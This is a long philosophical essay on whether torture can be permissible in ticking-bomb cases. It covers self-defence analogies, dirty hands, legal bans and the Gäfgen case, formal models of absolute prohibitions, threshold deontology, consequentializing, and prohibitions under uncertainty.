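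Steinhoff reaches the same conclusion from a case by Phillip Montague. A doctor who wants a heart patient to die swallows the pacemaker that the patient needs. Only an operation that will kill the doctor can recover it in time. Montague thinks the doctor should be the one to die, because it is his fault that anyone has to. By then the doctor is not attacking anybody. Steinhoff applies this reasoning to the film *Dirty Harry*, in which a kidnapper has left a girl to suffocate and a policeman presses his foot on the kidnapper's wounded leg until he says where she is. Steinhoff defends the policeman, and sees no morally relevant difference between torturing someone to avert a deadly threat that he culpably created and killing a culpable attacker in self-defence.

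Miller accepts that torture can be right in an emergency but thinks self-defence is a poor comparison, for three reasons. A torturer's own life is usually not in danger. Killing an attacker ends the threat, whereas after torturing a bomber, someone still has to find and disarm the bomb. Self-defence also normally requires an imminent threat, and if there is time to torture someone, there is often time to try something else. The last two points show why torture will seldom be necessary, but the ticking bomb argument already stipulates that it is. The first point is weak because a bystander may also kill an attacker to save a stranger.

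The difference between using a prisoner and removing a threat is more serious. McMahan replies that if nobody could ever be liable to be used, culpable attackers would gain protection by acting quickly. He finds it untenable that it might be permissible to disable the terrorist with agonising pain while he was planting the bomb, but not to cause him less pain an hour later to find out where he had put it. Absolutists may again deny that disabling pain is torture, but they then have to explain why that distinction matters enough to let the bomb go off.

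McMahan gives another example that is awkward for absolutists. The terrorist has locked himself in a fortified room. The police know that the bomb's location is probably written on a piece of paper in a safe next door, but the tool they need to open the safe makes a noise that will destroy his hearing and leave him in excruciating pain for days. They could instead break into his room and torture him, which would take just as long, be about as likely to work, and hurt him less. Opening the safe is not torture, because the police do not intend his pain. An absolute ban on torture therefore requires them to open the safe, even though this hurts him more. An absolutist can accept this, since a person's intentions may matter more than the amount of harm, but it is hard to say that the ban then protects the terrorist.

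McMahan also argues that absolutists cannot allow torture by consent. The journalist Christopher Hitchens arranged for professionals to waterboard him so that he could write about it, and McMahan thinks it would be absurd to accuse anyone involved of grave wrongdoing. An absolutist who accepts Miller's definition can agree with him, because under that definition an act is not torture if the person consents to it.

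Absolutists could avoid these comparisons with killing by rejecting all killing too, even in self-defence, but Miller thinks they would be giving up a great deal for consistency.

### Whether an act can be required and still wrong

Walzer himself answered that the leader should order the torture and will be guilty of a wrong if he does. A good politician sometimes has to get his hands dirty by doing wrong, and we can tell that he is good partly because he knows he has done so. Torturing the rebel remains a moral crime even if the leader would have failed the city by refusing.

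On one reading, this is a contradiction. If "required" means that torture is the only option in P(b), and "wrong" means that torture is not in P(b), then torture both is and is not in P(b). The leader's guilt does not remove the contradiction.

Matthew Kramer's work on moral conflict offers a better reading. He argues that a duty to do something and a duty not to do it conflict but do not contradict each other. It would be a contradiction to say that the leader both has and lacks a duty to save the residents. He can therefore have a duty to the residents to have the rebel tortured and a duty to the rebel not to, in which case he will breach a real duty whatever he does. If the duty to the residents is stronger, torture is the better choice, but it still wrongs the rebel, and the leader would owe him medical care, an apology and perhaps compensation.

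On this reading, the dirty-hands view is coherent but gives up the absolute prohibition, because torture is in P(b) and wrong only in Kramer's weaker sense. Someone who wants to keep the prohibition can instead say that torturing the rebel and letting the bombs explode are both impermissible. But then the leader has no permissible option, and it is unclear in what sense he is required to choose torture.

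McMahan would reject even the coherent version for a guilty prisoner. If the prisoner is liable, torturing him does not wrong him, so the leader's hands are clean. The view fits better when the victim is innocent. McMahan thinks it can be permissible to harm an innocent person to prevent a substantially greater harm, but that the person's right remains in force and is only overridden. Walzer's rebel presumably isn't innocent, but his exact role is uncertain because the leader knows only that he probably has the information. A leader who might be torturing someone for nothing has a reason to feel uneasy.

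McMahan mentions Christopher Finlay's argument that Walzer has it backwards, at least for followers of David Hume. Hume based morality on sentiments such as sympathy, and most people would sympathise with the residents and not the rebel. On this account, morality requires the torture, but the political principles that hold society together forbid it.

### Allowing the act and forbidding it by law

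Someone can think that torture is permissible in b without thinking that it should be legal there. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Miller calls law a blunt instrument because it has to deal with many people and situations through general rules. The police can fine an excellent driver for going slightly too fast on an empty road, even if he endangered nobody. When shipwrecked sailors killed and ate their cabin boy to survive, a court convicted them of murder. Their sentence was then commuted, but the law of murder gained no exception for such cases.

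McMahan supports an absolute legal ban for a more specific reason, which is that torturers have nearly always tortured innocent people or tortured for unjust ends, and they would try to exploit any exception. He thinks that deterring them matters far more than protecting the rare person who tortures with good reason. In the interview with Gutting, he says that two American agents who had tortured people later thanked Shue for his 1978 article. The article argued at length against torture but admitted that the moral ban was not absolute, and this admission had made the agents feel they could torture without doing wrong.

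Miller and McMahan disagree slightly about what should happen to an officer who tortures a bomber and saves the city. Miller would dismiss him, try him and convict him, and then commute his sentence to something like a day in prison. He also suggests that the officer might be able to plead necessity, a legal justification for breaking the law to avoid a greater evil, but a successful plea would probably prevent the conviction Miller wants. McMahan is inclined to rule out the plea and let judges be lenient in sentencing. Under either proposal, the law will not deter officers much if they can count on leniency, and if they cannot, an officer who does the right thing may go to prison for years.

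Dershowitz draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks that if torture is justified in some emergencies, the law should openly permit and control it. Under his proposal, an official would apply to a judge for a torture warrant, much as police apply for permission to tap a phone. The judge would decide whether the emergency was real, and there would be a record of who had authorised what. This would avoid the hypocrisy of forbidding torture in public while expecting someone to do it in secret.

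Miller makes several objections to the comparison with phone taps. Torture is a much greater evil than a loss of privacy, and it is harder to limit, because an interrogator who gets no answer has a reason to try something worse. If judges issued warrants only in extreme emergencies, the warrants would produce very little information. Miller also thinks that police forces, armies and prisons adopt torture easily and find it hard to give up. Israel permitted limited forms of torture until 1999, and an Israeli human rights group reported that violence, painful tying and humiliation were still routine in interrogations between 2001 and 2003.

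The Israeli evidence supports Miller's claim that torture is hard to remove once an institution has adopted it. But the abuses of 2001 to 2003 happened when torture was illegal, and Dershowitz could cite them as evidence that a ban only hides it. Miller's better evidence is that Australia and some other democracies have greatly reduced torture by police through bans, training and video recording of interviews. Steinhoff, who defends torture in more cases than Miller does, also opposes torture warrants.

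### Gäfgen v. Germany

German police faced a real emergency of this kind in 2002. Magnus Gäfgen, a law student in Frankfurt, had kidnapped Jakob von Metzler, the eleven-year-old son of a banker, and demanded a million euros. Police watched him collect the ransom and arrested him later the same day. He gave misleading answers about where the boy was. The next morning Wolfgang Daschner, the deputy head of the Frankfurt police, ordered an officer to threaten Gäfgen with severe pain and to inflict it if necessary. The officer made the threat, and within about ten minutes Gäfgen told him where to look. Gäfgen had suffocated Jakob on the day of the kidnapping.

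The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes this case among real ones that resemble the ticking bomb. The case meets nearly every condition in the calculation above, since the police had the right man, he knew where the boy was, and he told the truth. But nobody could have reached the boy in time, and the police had no way of knowing this. The case also concerns a threat, because Gäfgen talked before anyone carried it out.

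Daschner wrote a note for the police file describing what he had ordered. In 2004 a Frankfurt court convicted him of instructing a subordinate officer to commit coercion, and convicted the officer of coercion. It rejected the argument that they had acted out of necessity, because the German constitution protects human dignity without exception. But it gave them very mild penalties, suspended fines of 10,800 euros for Daschner and 3,600 euros for the officer, which neither had to pay unless he offended again.

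Another court had sentenced Gäfgen to life imprisonment for murder in 2003. The judges refused to use the confessions he made to the police, because of the threat, but he confessed again at his trial. He then complained to the European Court of Human Rights, whose Grand Chamber ruled in *Gäfgen v. Germany* in June 2010. It made three main findings:

- The threat was inhuman treatment, which Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights prohibits, but it was not severe enough to be torture.
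- Germany had not made up for this, partly because the fines were almost token and would not deter other officers.
- Gäfgen's trial had still been fair, since his conviction rested on the new confession.

The judges ruled by eleven votes to six that Germany had breached Article 3, and by the same margin that the trial had been fair. They held that officials may not ill-treat a suspect, whatever he has done, even to save someone's life. In 2011 a German court awarded Gäfgen 3,000 euros in compensation for the threat.

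The Frankfurt court did roughly what Miller and McMahan recommend when it convicted both men but punished them lightly because of their motives. The Grand Chamber thought the punishment was too light. If an almost token fine undermines an absolute legal ban, so does a day in prison. McMahan's version is compatible with this ruling if judges still impose a substantial penalty, even on an officer who saves the city. McMahan seems willing to accept this, since he wants anyone considering torture to feel that he would be sacrificing himself.

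### Why an absolute law does not settle the moral question

Article 2(2) of the UN Convention against Torture allows no exceptions to the ban on torture, even for war, the threat of war, political instability or any other emergency. A ticking bomb would be such an emergency, so a state that tortured the bomber would break the treaty even if doing so saved the city.

This determines what the law is, but it does not show that the second premise of the ticking bomb argument is false. The governments that accepted Article 2(2) did not have to agree on why it should have no exceptions. Someone like Fried can support it because they think torture is never permissible, while McMahan can support it because he thinks governments would abuse any exception, even though the two disagree about whether torture is ever permissible. McMahan gives other examples of acts that may sometimes be permissible but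 that the law might reasonably ban outright, such as intentionally killing civilians in war.

Defenders of torture make a similar mistake in the other direction when they use the ticking bomb example to argue for changing the law. The example assumes there is no error or abuse, so it provides no evidence of how often officials would make errors or commit abuses if torture were legal.

A law can still affect what an officer ought to do, because breaking it may weaken a rule that protects many other people. But Miller distinguishes this effect from the mere fact that torture is illegal, which he thinks has little or no moral weight when thousands of lives are at stake. We can also stipulate that breaking the law in b will do it no lasting damage. McMahan adds that soldiers or police could one day face a situation close to b, knowing that torture is a crime and that they will be severely punished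 if they commit it. They would still have to decide whether to obey the law.

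## What absolute prohibitions do to an evaluation by situation

An absolute ban on torture keeps torture out of P(s) in every situation, including the ticking bomb case. In most situations this changes nothing, because torture isn't an option or wouldn't be the best one anyway. Where the ban matters, its effect depends on how one builds it into the method that produces P(s). The differences between ways of building it in are easiest to see in a method that gives each option a number.

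### Three ways to add a ban

Suppose every option a in a situation s has a score, v(a, s), which measures how strong the case for it is, leaving aside any absolute prohibition. A utilitarian could use the total welfare that would result, and a follower of Ross could use the balance of pro tanto reasons. Suppose also that the agent knows all the facts and has a finite number of options. Without absolute prohibitions, P(s) contains the option with the highest score, or all the options that tie for it. P(s) is never empty, because any finite list of numbers has a maximum.

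Now let F stand for a set of act types that are forbidden everywhere, no longer for a list of facts. Nagel (1972), in *War and Massacre*, describes absolutism as a limit on utilitarian reasoning, not a substitute for it. His absolutist tries to do as much good as possible without committing murder or any other forbidden act. There are at least three ways to put this into the model:

- Filter: remove every option of a type in F, then rank the remaining options by score.
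- Minus infinity: give every option of a type in F a score of −∞, then choose the highest score as usual.
- Lexical priority: rank options by how few violations they involve, and use the scores only to break ties, as a dictionary uses the second letter only for words with the same first letter.

Suppose the police are looking for a kidnapped child, and F contains torture.

| Option | Violations | Score |
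|---|---|---|
| Question the suspect | 0 | 20 |
| Search the district | 0 | 35 |
| Torture the suspect | 1 | 900 |

All three methods return {search the district}. They agree whenever at least one option involves no violation, but differ when every option involves one. On Ross's reading of Kant, breaking a promise is a forbidden type of act. Suppose a man has promised each of two friends that he will drive them to the airport, and has promised his sister that he will be at her wedding at the same hour.

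| Option | Promises broken | Score | Filter | Minus infinity | Lexical priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive both friends | 1 | 40 | impermissible | permissible | permissible |
| Go to the wedding | 2 | 60 | impermissible | permissible | impermissible |
| Stay in bed | 3 | 5 | impermissible | permissible | impermissible |

The filter removes every option, so P(s) is empty. Minus infinity permits them all. Adding −∞ to −∞ gives −∞, so breaking two or three promises scores the same as breaking one. All three options therefore tie for the highest score, and the man may stay in bed. Of the three methods, only lexical priority gives a sensible result in his case.

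However, only the filter makes the prohibition absolute. The other two methods permit a violation when every available act violates the prohibition. Someone who prefers lexical priority must therefore accept that breaking a promise is permissible if every alternative breaks more promises, which is a slightly weaker claim than the absolutist's.

The filter also fits Nagel's remark that many people feel things have already gone wrong when someone admits certain measures into consideration, and not only when he decides that their benefits outweigh their disadvantages. The filter removes torture before anyone has to work out the 900 in the first table, while lexical priority keeps it on the list and rejects it when the options are compared.

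### When nothing is permissible

With a filter, P(s) is empty whenever every option belongs to a type in F. Whether this can happen depends on what F contains. Nagel argues that an absolute ban on bringing about the death of an innocent person would be incoherent. If a doctor has only enough medicine for one of two patients, one will die whatever she does, so the ban would leave her no permissible option. He concludes that absolute prohibitions must apply to what people do to others, not to everything that happens to others as a result. Giving the medicine to one patient is not killing the other, so an absolute ban on killing would not rule it out.

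Restricting F to things a person does guarantees a permissible option if refraining is always possible. Suppose that every situation has an option, "refrain", that does not belong to any type in F. The filter never removes this option, so P(s) always has at least one member. Refraining may have a terrible score, but it breaks no ban. Bans on torture, lying and murder can't conflict with each other, because someone who keeps still and says nothing obeys them all.

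Sometimes, though, a person cannot avoid a forbidden act by keeping still. *Torture and the Balance of Evils* (Michael Moore, 1989) discusses Philippa Foot's example of a runaway trolley whose driver will run over five workmen unless he steers onto another track, where he will run over one. He will kill somebody either way. If F contains killing, he has no permissible option, but if it contains only intentional killing, he may steer towards the one. Wider bans make such conflicts more common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about theories that hold people responsible for everything their choices could have changed. On such a theory, a rescuer who throws a rope to two drowning people violates a duty to a third.

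Absolute duties to act remove the guarantee that some option is always permissible. A duty always to save people in danger is the same as a ban on failing to save them, and refraining from action usually means failing to save them. If torture and leaving citizens to die are both absolutely prohibited, the leader in Walzer's dirty-hands case has no permissible option. Two duties to rescue can also conflict without a ban on any act such as torture, as when two people are drowning too far apart for one rescuer to save both.

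Alan Donagan, an American philosopher who defended absolute prohibitions, avoided conflicts between them and the duty to help by limiting that duty. He held that people must promote the well-being of others only by acts that are permissible in themselves, so a duty to rescue someone can never require torture. Donagan accepted that a person who has already done something wrong, for example by making promises that he cannot all keep, can be left with no permissible option. But he thought that under a consistent morality, someone who had done nothing wrong would always have one.

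Nagel thinks absolute prohibitions might leave a person with no choice that isn't wrong. He calls this a moral blind alley and says people often get into one through their own fault, for example by becoming engaged to two people. He also asks whether the world, or someone else's actions, could force an innocent person to choose between two abominable acts. Nagel denies that a moral view with this result must contain a contradiction, though most people feel that it must. Kramer makes a similar denial about conflicting duties. Nagel thinks the result conflicts only with the principle that people can always do what they ought to do. If a man ought to avoid doing X and also ought to avoid not doing X, and these duties combine into a duty to avoid both, then he ought to do something impossible.

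Nagel allows for blind alleys even though he restricts absolute prohibitions to what people do. A person can nearly always refrain from acts like murder and torture, but Nagel also thinks that letting a catastrophe happen can be wrong in a way that no appeal to the ban on such acts can justify. In terms of the model, he sometimes adds "letting a catastrophe happen" to F, and Donagan never does. On Donagan's view there is always something permissible to do, but someone who lets a city burn when only torture could save it has acted entirely rightly. Nagel can say that neither choice is right, but he cannot tell the person which to make.

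The class notes *Nagel's absolutism* contrast Nagel with Alan Gewirth, another absolutist, whose view, like Donagan's, allows no blind alleys. It seems reasonable to prefer Gewirth and Donagan if P(s) is meant to guide choices. An empty P(s) is less of a defect if it is meant to record what people may fairly hold against an agent.

### One violation that would prevent five

The scoring model does not specify whose violations count. *The Cost of Constraints* (2021) describes five people who are each about to murder a different innocent victim. A sixth person, Protagonist, can prevent all five murders only by killing another innocent person.

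| Option | Killings by Protagonist | Killings by anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain | 0 | 5 |
| Kill | 1 | 1 |

Lexical priority requires Protagonist to refrain if it counts only his own killings, but to kill if it counts everyone's. The filter has no such ambiguity, because it removes options from Protagonist's list, which doesn't include other people's murders.

Robert Nozick called a view that counts everyone's violations of rights a "utilitarianism of rights". His own view was that rights are side constraints, which limit what a person may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of reducing violations. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, explains the difference with a case in which somebody will kill two people unless you kill one. Nagel makes the same point when he says that absolutism requires people to avoid murder at all costs, not to prevent it at all costs. Fried likewise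 forbids torturing a member of a torture ring, even to stop his accomplices.

A ranking of options may not match an absolute prohibition even if it counts only the agent's own violations. Suppose a man knows that he will murder five people tomorrow unless he murders one today. If the ranking adds up his murders over his whole life, murdering one person today comes out better, but an absolutist forbids that too. To match the absolutist's verdict, the ranking has to count only violations that are part of the option he is now choosing.

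Samuel Scheffler argued that prohibitions of this kind are paradoxical. If murder is so objectionable, it seems that there should be as little of it as possible, so it is strange to forbid one murder that would prevent five. All six potential victims have the same claim not to be murdered, so we can't defend the prohibition by saying that the one matters more than the five.

One reply is that each person has a special responsibility for what he does himself. Critics find this self-absorbed, because Protagonist seems to be letting four more people die so that he can stay morally pure. Nagel thinks the criticism rests on two confusions. Murder can stain someone's character only if there is already something wrong with murder, so the wish to stay pure cannot be the basic reason against it. And if killing were justified, a person who killed would not be sacrificing his integrity. This answers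 the charge of self-absorption well, but it assumes that the killing would be wrong, which is what Scheffler wants explained.

Another reply is that wrongs to different people do not add up, because nobody suffers the total. But then harms to different people presumably don't add up either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that there would be no reason to turn a trolley away from five people and towards one. There would also be no reason not to turn it away from one person and towards five.

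Frances Kamm replies by appealing to the victim's status. She distinguishes how many people are killed from how inviolable people are, meaning how far morality protects them against others who would harm them for some purpose. If killing one person to prevent five murders is impermissible, everyone is more inviolable than they would otherwise be, including the five, although more people die. The murderers wrong their five victims but do not lower anyone's status, because what they do is impermissible. Inviolability depends on which options are in P(s), not on what happens afterwards, so Protagonist cannot increase it by killing someone.

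Kamm's reply explains how the prohibition could reflect concern for victims and not just for the agent's conscience. It has two weaknesses. First, if people were less inviolable, others would be allowed to do more to save them, and one may ask why it is a higher status to be protected from killing than to be someone others may save by killing. Second, even if a high status would be good to have, that doesn't show that we have it.

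Inviolability also comes in degrees. If it is wrong to kill a person to save five but permissible to do so to save a million, that person has strong but not absolute protection. Kamm's argument could therefore support a strong constraint on killing without showing that killing belongs in F.

Nagel tentatively suggests a different connection with the victim, that one should be able to justify to a person what one does to him. Someone rescuing several people from a fire can say to the man he leaves behind, "I have to leave you to save the others." Nagel thinks an interrogator cannot similarly explain to a prisoner that he must pull out his fingernails to get the names of his confederates. A utilitarian would say that the interrogator can, if enough lives are at stake and the prisoner is reasonable. Nagel answers that this is a justification to the world at large, and that doing something horrible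 to a person creates a special relation to him which needs its own defence. He admits that the idea needs much more work, but it does explain why the five murders might not settle the matter, since they have nothing to do with Protagonist's victim.

### Thresholds

Threshold deontologists accept that it is wrong to kill one person to prevent five murders, but they deny that it would be wrong however many people would otherwise die. Alexander (2000), in *Deontology at the Threshold*, discusses the example of Michael Moore, who wrote about Israeli interrogators who tortured suspects for information that might save many lives. According to Alexander, Moore holds that one may not torture or kill an innocent person to save two or three others, but that doing so becomes permissible, and perhaps obligatory, if it would save enough people.

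Suppose the threshold is 1,000 lives and Nagel's blind alleys begin at the same number. A person can either torture one innocent victim or refrain.

| Lives that torture would save | P(s) for an absolutist | P(s) for Moore | P(s) for Nagel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | {refrain} | {refrain} | {refrain} |
| 999 | {refrain} | {refrain} | {refrain} |
| 1,000 | {refrain} | {torture}, or both options | empty |

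Nagel thinks people should obey absolute restrictions unless the case for breaking them is overwhelmingly strong and extremely certain. He adds that a violation does not become all right even then, so this is not a threshold, though it resembles one. Moore and Nagel might therefore both understand why someone tortured the victim in the last row, but only Moore would say it was permissible.

Alexander objects that any threshold is arbitrary. If the threshold is 1,000 lives, a person must let 999 people die rather than torture the victim, but if one more person is in danger, he may torture the victim to save them all. It is hard to see how one more life could make so much difference, or why the threshold should be 1,000 and not 900 or 2,000. According to *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), his complaint is that thresholds are alien to deontology and that its defenders add them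 only to escape devastating counterexamples.

A threshold needs no separate rule if it follows from how strong the duty is. Suppose the duty not to torture an innocent person counts for as much as 1,000 lives. Torture then scores −1 when it would save 999 people and +1 when it would save 1,001. The verdict changes, but the scores are close, so neither choice is much better than the other near the threshold. Any method that compares reasons has such tipping points. A utilitarian who can help only one of two groups will switch from helping the first group to helping the second once the second would gain slightly more, and few people would call that arbitrary.

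This reply does not explain why the duty is worth 1,000 lives, but people usually can't give exact weights to other duties either. Nobody knows exactly how serious an accident must be before one should break a promise in order to help the victims. The true threshold may be vague, so that torture is clearly wrong when it would save ten people, clearly permissible when it would save ten million, and not clearly either for many numbers in between.

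Treating the threshold as a weight also gives better results when there are several victims. Suppose that torturing two innocent people would save 1,500 others. If the ban no longer applies once 1,000 lives are at stake, the torture is permissible, and it might still be permissible to torture a hundred people to save the same 1,500. If each victim counts for 1,000 lives, torturing even two is impermissible, because together they count for 2,000.

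The drawback is that threshold deontology then looks much like Ross's theory with larger numbers. Cook, who defends the view under the name "moderate deontology", lists three worries about it, including that it is really a kind of pluralism, in which several sorts of reason compete. That may not be a serious objection, since Ross was a deontologist too. But torture is then no longer in F and instead has a very large finite penalty, which Fried rejected when he said that benefits could not be weighed against the ban.

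### Reproducing the bans with a ranking of outcomes

Some philosophers think that a consequentialist can reproduce even an absolute prohibition, which seems to be the opposite of consequentialism, by ranking outcomes in the right way. They call this consequentialising a theory. James Dreier's method, which Brown quotes, is to count whatever matters according to the theory as part of the consequences. If a theory forbids breaking promises, the consequentialist version counts a broken promise as a bad consequence, and if the ban is absolute, it gives broken promises a negative weight that takes lexical priority over everything else. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (Schroeder 2017) describes another version, in which each agent assigns infinite disvalue to her own lies. That version treats one lie and two lies as equally bad, so lexical priority is better.

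The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes a general recipe, the Footian Procedure:

1. Find out which options the original theory permits in each situation.
2. Rank the outcomes of the permissible options above the outcomes of the impermissible ones.
3. Say that an option is permissible if no alternative has a higher-ranking outcome.

The recipe needs a broad idea of an outcome. If an outcome included only what an act causes, two acts with the same effects would have to get the same verdict, even if only one was torture. Consequentialists now usually count everything that would be true if someone performed the act as part of its outcome, including the act itself.

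The ranking also has to depend on who is choosing. Suppose Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. A bystander would presumably prefer one broken promise to two, so on an impartial ranking Abe should break his. Douglas Portmore and other consequentialisers therefore let Abe give the highest rank to the outcome in which he keeps his promise, because he has a special responsibility for his own actions. Schroeder adds that value may also have to be relative to time. For the man who will murder five people tomorrow, today's ranking has to count today's murder as worse than tomorrow's five.

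Brown argues that some theories cannot be consequentialised at all. He defines consequentialism as the view that there is exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds, from worse to better, and that an option is permissible if and only if its world is at least as good as every alternative. He then proves that a theory fits this definition exactly when it meets three conditions:

- Agent neutrality: if two people faced a choice between the same worlds, the same options would be permissible for both.
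- No moral dilemmas: P(s) is never empty.
- Dominance: if x is permissible in one situation and y is not, y is never permissible in any situation where x is also available.

Absolute prohibitions on a person's own acts break the first condition. Imagine one world in which only Abe commits a murder and another in which only Bert does. If each had to choose between these worlds, the prohibition would require Abe to choose the second and Bert to choose the first. No single ranking can put each world above the other.

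Brown considers giving each person a separate ranking, and agrees that this reproduces some of the verdicts. He objects that there would then be no single good that everyone ought to maximise. One could try to combine the rankings into a single list that includes "this world, for Abe" and "this world, for Bert". But nobody ever chooses between being Abe and being Bert, so many different lists would fit the verdicts equally well. Brown's argument is a good reason not to call the resulting theory consequentialist, at least on his definition, but one can still use the separate rankings.

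A theory with empty permissible sets breaks the second condition. If the ranking is complete, a finite set of worlds always has a best one, so something is always permissible. Making the ranking incomplete, so that neither of two terrible acts is better than the other and they are not equally good either, still leaves both permissible, much as minus infinity did with the broken promises. Brown argues that an option that isn't worse than any alternative is one of the best, and that a consequentialist must permit it. He gives the example of a guide who promises to show a visitor one of the most impressive sights in Britain and takes her to Salisbury Cathedral. If Stonehenge is not more impressive, the visitor cannot complain, even if the two can't be compared.

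The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Martin Peterson has suggested a circular ranking. If A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A, then each option is worse than some alternative, so all three are impermissible. This gives the right verdicts for three options, but it uses "better" in an odd sense. The sense is even odder with only two options, because each would have to be better than the other. Dreier thinks it simpler to say that theories are implausible if they allow such dilemmas, where every option is impermissible, and Brown also doubts that dilemmas exist.

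The filter is compatible with the third condition. Suppose y is impermissible in a situation where x is permissible. Then either y is of a type in F, which makes it impermissible everywhere, or it has a lower score than x. In both cases y is impermissible wherever x is available, provided that the types and scores of options do not depend on what else the agent could do. Most theories that break this condition accept less than the best. Brown's example is a theory that permits any option with at least 80 per cent of the highest available welfare. If the options are worth 80, 100 and 120, the option worth 100 is permissible and the option worth 80 is wrong. If the option worth 120 is removed, both remaining options are permissible.

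Donagan thinks that people who have done nothing wrong always have a permissible option, so an absolutist like him can reproduce his verdicts in their situations with a ranking for each person at each time. The ranking must take into account the act itself and any intention that makes it an act of a forbidden type. Nagel's blind alleys, where every option is wrong, require a more unusual kind of evaluation.

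The ranking may match the verdicts without explaining them. Ross and E. F. Carritt thought that a broken promise is bad only because it is wrong to break promises, so a theory that derives the wrongness from the badness gets the explanation backwards. Christopher Howard raises a similar objection using a case in which the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. He argues that the reason not to kill is the sixth person's value, whereas the consequentialiser has to appeal to your preference for keeping your own hands clean. Portmore replies that the preference may itself come from the victim's value. You ought to respect him, so you ought to prefer not to use him as a mere means, and this is why killing him is wrong. Howard's objection doesn't refute this reply, but the preference seems to add little, since respect for the victim already explains why you should not kill him.

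Dreier thinks a theory and its consequentialist counterpart are the same theory in different notation, like a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit, so he sees no reason to prefer either. Seth Lazar has a practical reason for building a ranking even if it explains nothing. Decision theory ranks choices by the probabilities and values of their possible outcomes, and a list of forbidden acts does not supply those values.

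## Absolute prohibitions when the facts are uncertain

A method that returns P(s) needs every fact about the situation, but people usually have to choose without knowing all of them. Anscombe thought it was always unjust for a court to punish a man for something he clearly did not do, but a jury is hardly ever certain whether the defendant committed the crime. An absolutist therefore has to say what people may do when an option might be of a forbidden type.

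Telling people to choose an option in P(s) is no use if they don't know which situation they are in. An option in P(s) can also be a terrible choice on the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives Frank Jackson's example of a doctor, Jill, who has three drugs for a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint but won't cure it. One of drugs B and C will cure it and the other will kill him, but she can't tell which. Jill should surely prescribe A, although she knows that one of the other drugs would be better. So what she may do on her evidence is a separate question from what P(s) contains.

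### How likely a violation has to be

Let p be the probability, on the agent's evidence, that an option belongs to a type in F, the set of forbidden types. There are three obvious rules:

- Zero tolerance: the agent may not choose the option if p is above 0, whatever the benefits.
- Certainty: the agent may not choose the option if p is 1, but large enough benefits can justify it if p is any lower.
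- Probability limit: the agent may not choose the option if p is above some number t between 0 and 1, but large enough benefits can justify it if p is below t.

A zero-tolerance rule, which forbids any act that has some chance of violating an absolute prohibition, forbids almost everything. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, points out that whatever a person does, there is some chance that he is breaking a promise he has forgotten. If breaking promises is absolutely prohibited, the rule forbids even staying in bed. Giving violations a value of minus infinity has a similar result, because an act with a one-in-a-billion chance of being a violation then has an expected value of minus infinity.

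The certainty rule has the opposite fault. Almost nothing has a probability of exactly 1, so the ban would almost never apply. A judge who was 99.9 per cent sure that a man was innocent could have him hanged to prevent a riot.

A probability limit seems more sensible. Unlike the threshold in threshold deontology, it still allows an absolutist to say that no benefit could justify an act he knows to be of a forbidden type.

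### The two skiers

Jackson and Smith (2006) argue against any such limit in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* with an example about skiers, which Tarsney retells in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. Two skiers are coming down a mountain on different paths. Each is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. Suppose you ought to shoot a skier who is trying to kill people, but may never shoot one who doesn't know of the danger. You can't tell which kind either skier is.

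Let the limit be 0.05, and suppose that each skier has a 0.04 chance of being innocent, independently of the other. The argument then has four steps:

1. The chance that the first skier is innocent is below the limit, and shooting him will save ten people, so you ought to shoot him.
2. For the same reason, you ought to shoot the second skier.
3. Therefore, you ought to shoot both.
4. The chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.96² = 0.0784, which is above the limit, so you may not shoot both.

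The limit thus leads to contradictory instructions. In *Morality Under Risk*, Lee-Stronach (2018) quotes Jackson and Smith, who call this an "especially implausible kind of moral dilemma". The same problem arises with safer acts, but only after more of them. If each act has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of killing an innocent person, the combined risk passes the limit of 0.05 after 513 acts.

The third step relies on agglomeration, the principle that if you ought to do A and you ought to do B, you ought to do both. Huemer shows why this needs a qualification. Susan can defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue wire, but if she cuts both, it will explode. Under his more careful principle, which he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong", if it is appropriate to do A whether or not you do B, and appropriate to do B whether or not you do A, then it is appropriate to do both. Susan's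 case doesn't meet this condition, but the skiers' case seems to, because shooting one skier doesn't affect whether the other is innocent or how many people his avalanche would kill.

An absolutist might reply that the limit applies only to single acts. Jackson and Smith therefore suppose that you can kill both skiers with one bullet. That is apparently a single act with a risk of 0.0784, so the absolutist would have to say that you may kill both skiers with two bullets but not with one.

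### Criminal trials

Huemer notes that many absolutists would allow you to shoot a skier who innocently endangers others, so he prefers an example about punishment. If courts may convict only when they are certain, they can never punish anyone. If they may convict on weaker evidence, they will sometimes punish innocent people, and whoever sets up the courts knows this.

Suppose the limit is 0.05 and courts are a thousand times more cautious, convicting only when the chance of innocence is below 1 in 20,000. A million convictions close to that level would still include about fifty innocent people. If the limit applies to the whole series of trials, it rules out almost any system of criminal justice in a large country.

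Anscombe could answer that a court which makes an honest mistake is not punishing a man for something he *clearly* did not do. The people who set up the courts know that some defendants will suffer unjustly, but nobody knows which ones. This is a fair defence of the courts, but it gives the jury no guidance. If the absolute ban applies only when a man is clearly innocent, it does not protect a defendant who has a 30 per cent chance of being innocent. Some other principle has to protect him, and benefits might outweigh that principle.

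### Assessing the risk to each victim

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, defend a probability limit by basing the prohibition on what each individual is entitled to object to. The first skier can object if you shoot him when he is too likely to be innocent, but the risk to the second skier doesn't add to his complaint. Each skier faces a risk of 0.04, which is below the limit, and nobody faces the combined risk of 0.0784, so you may shoot both of them with one bullet or two. Courts may likewise convict any number of defendants if the evidence against each is strong enough.

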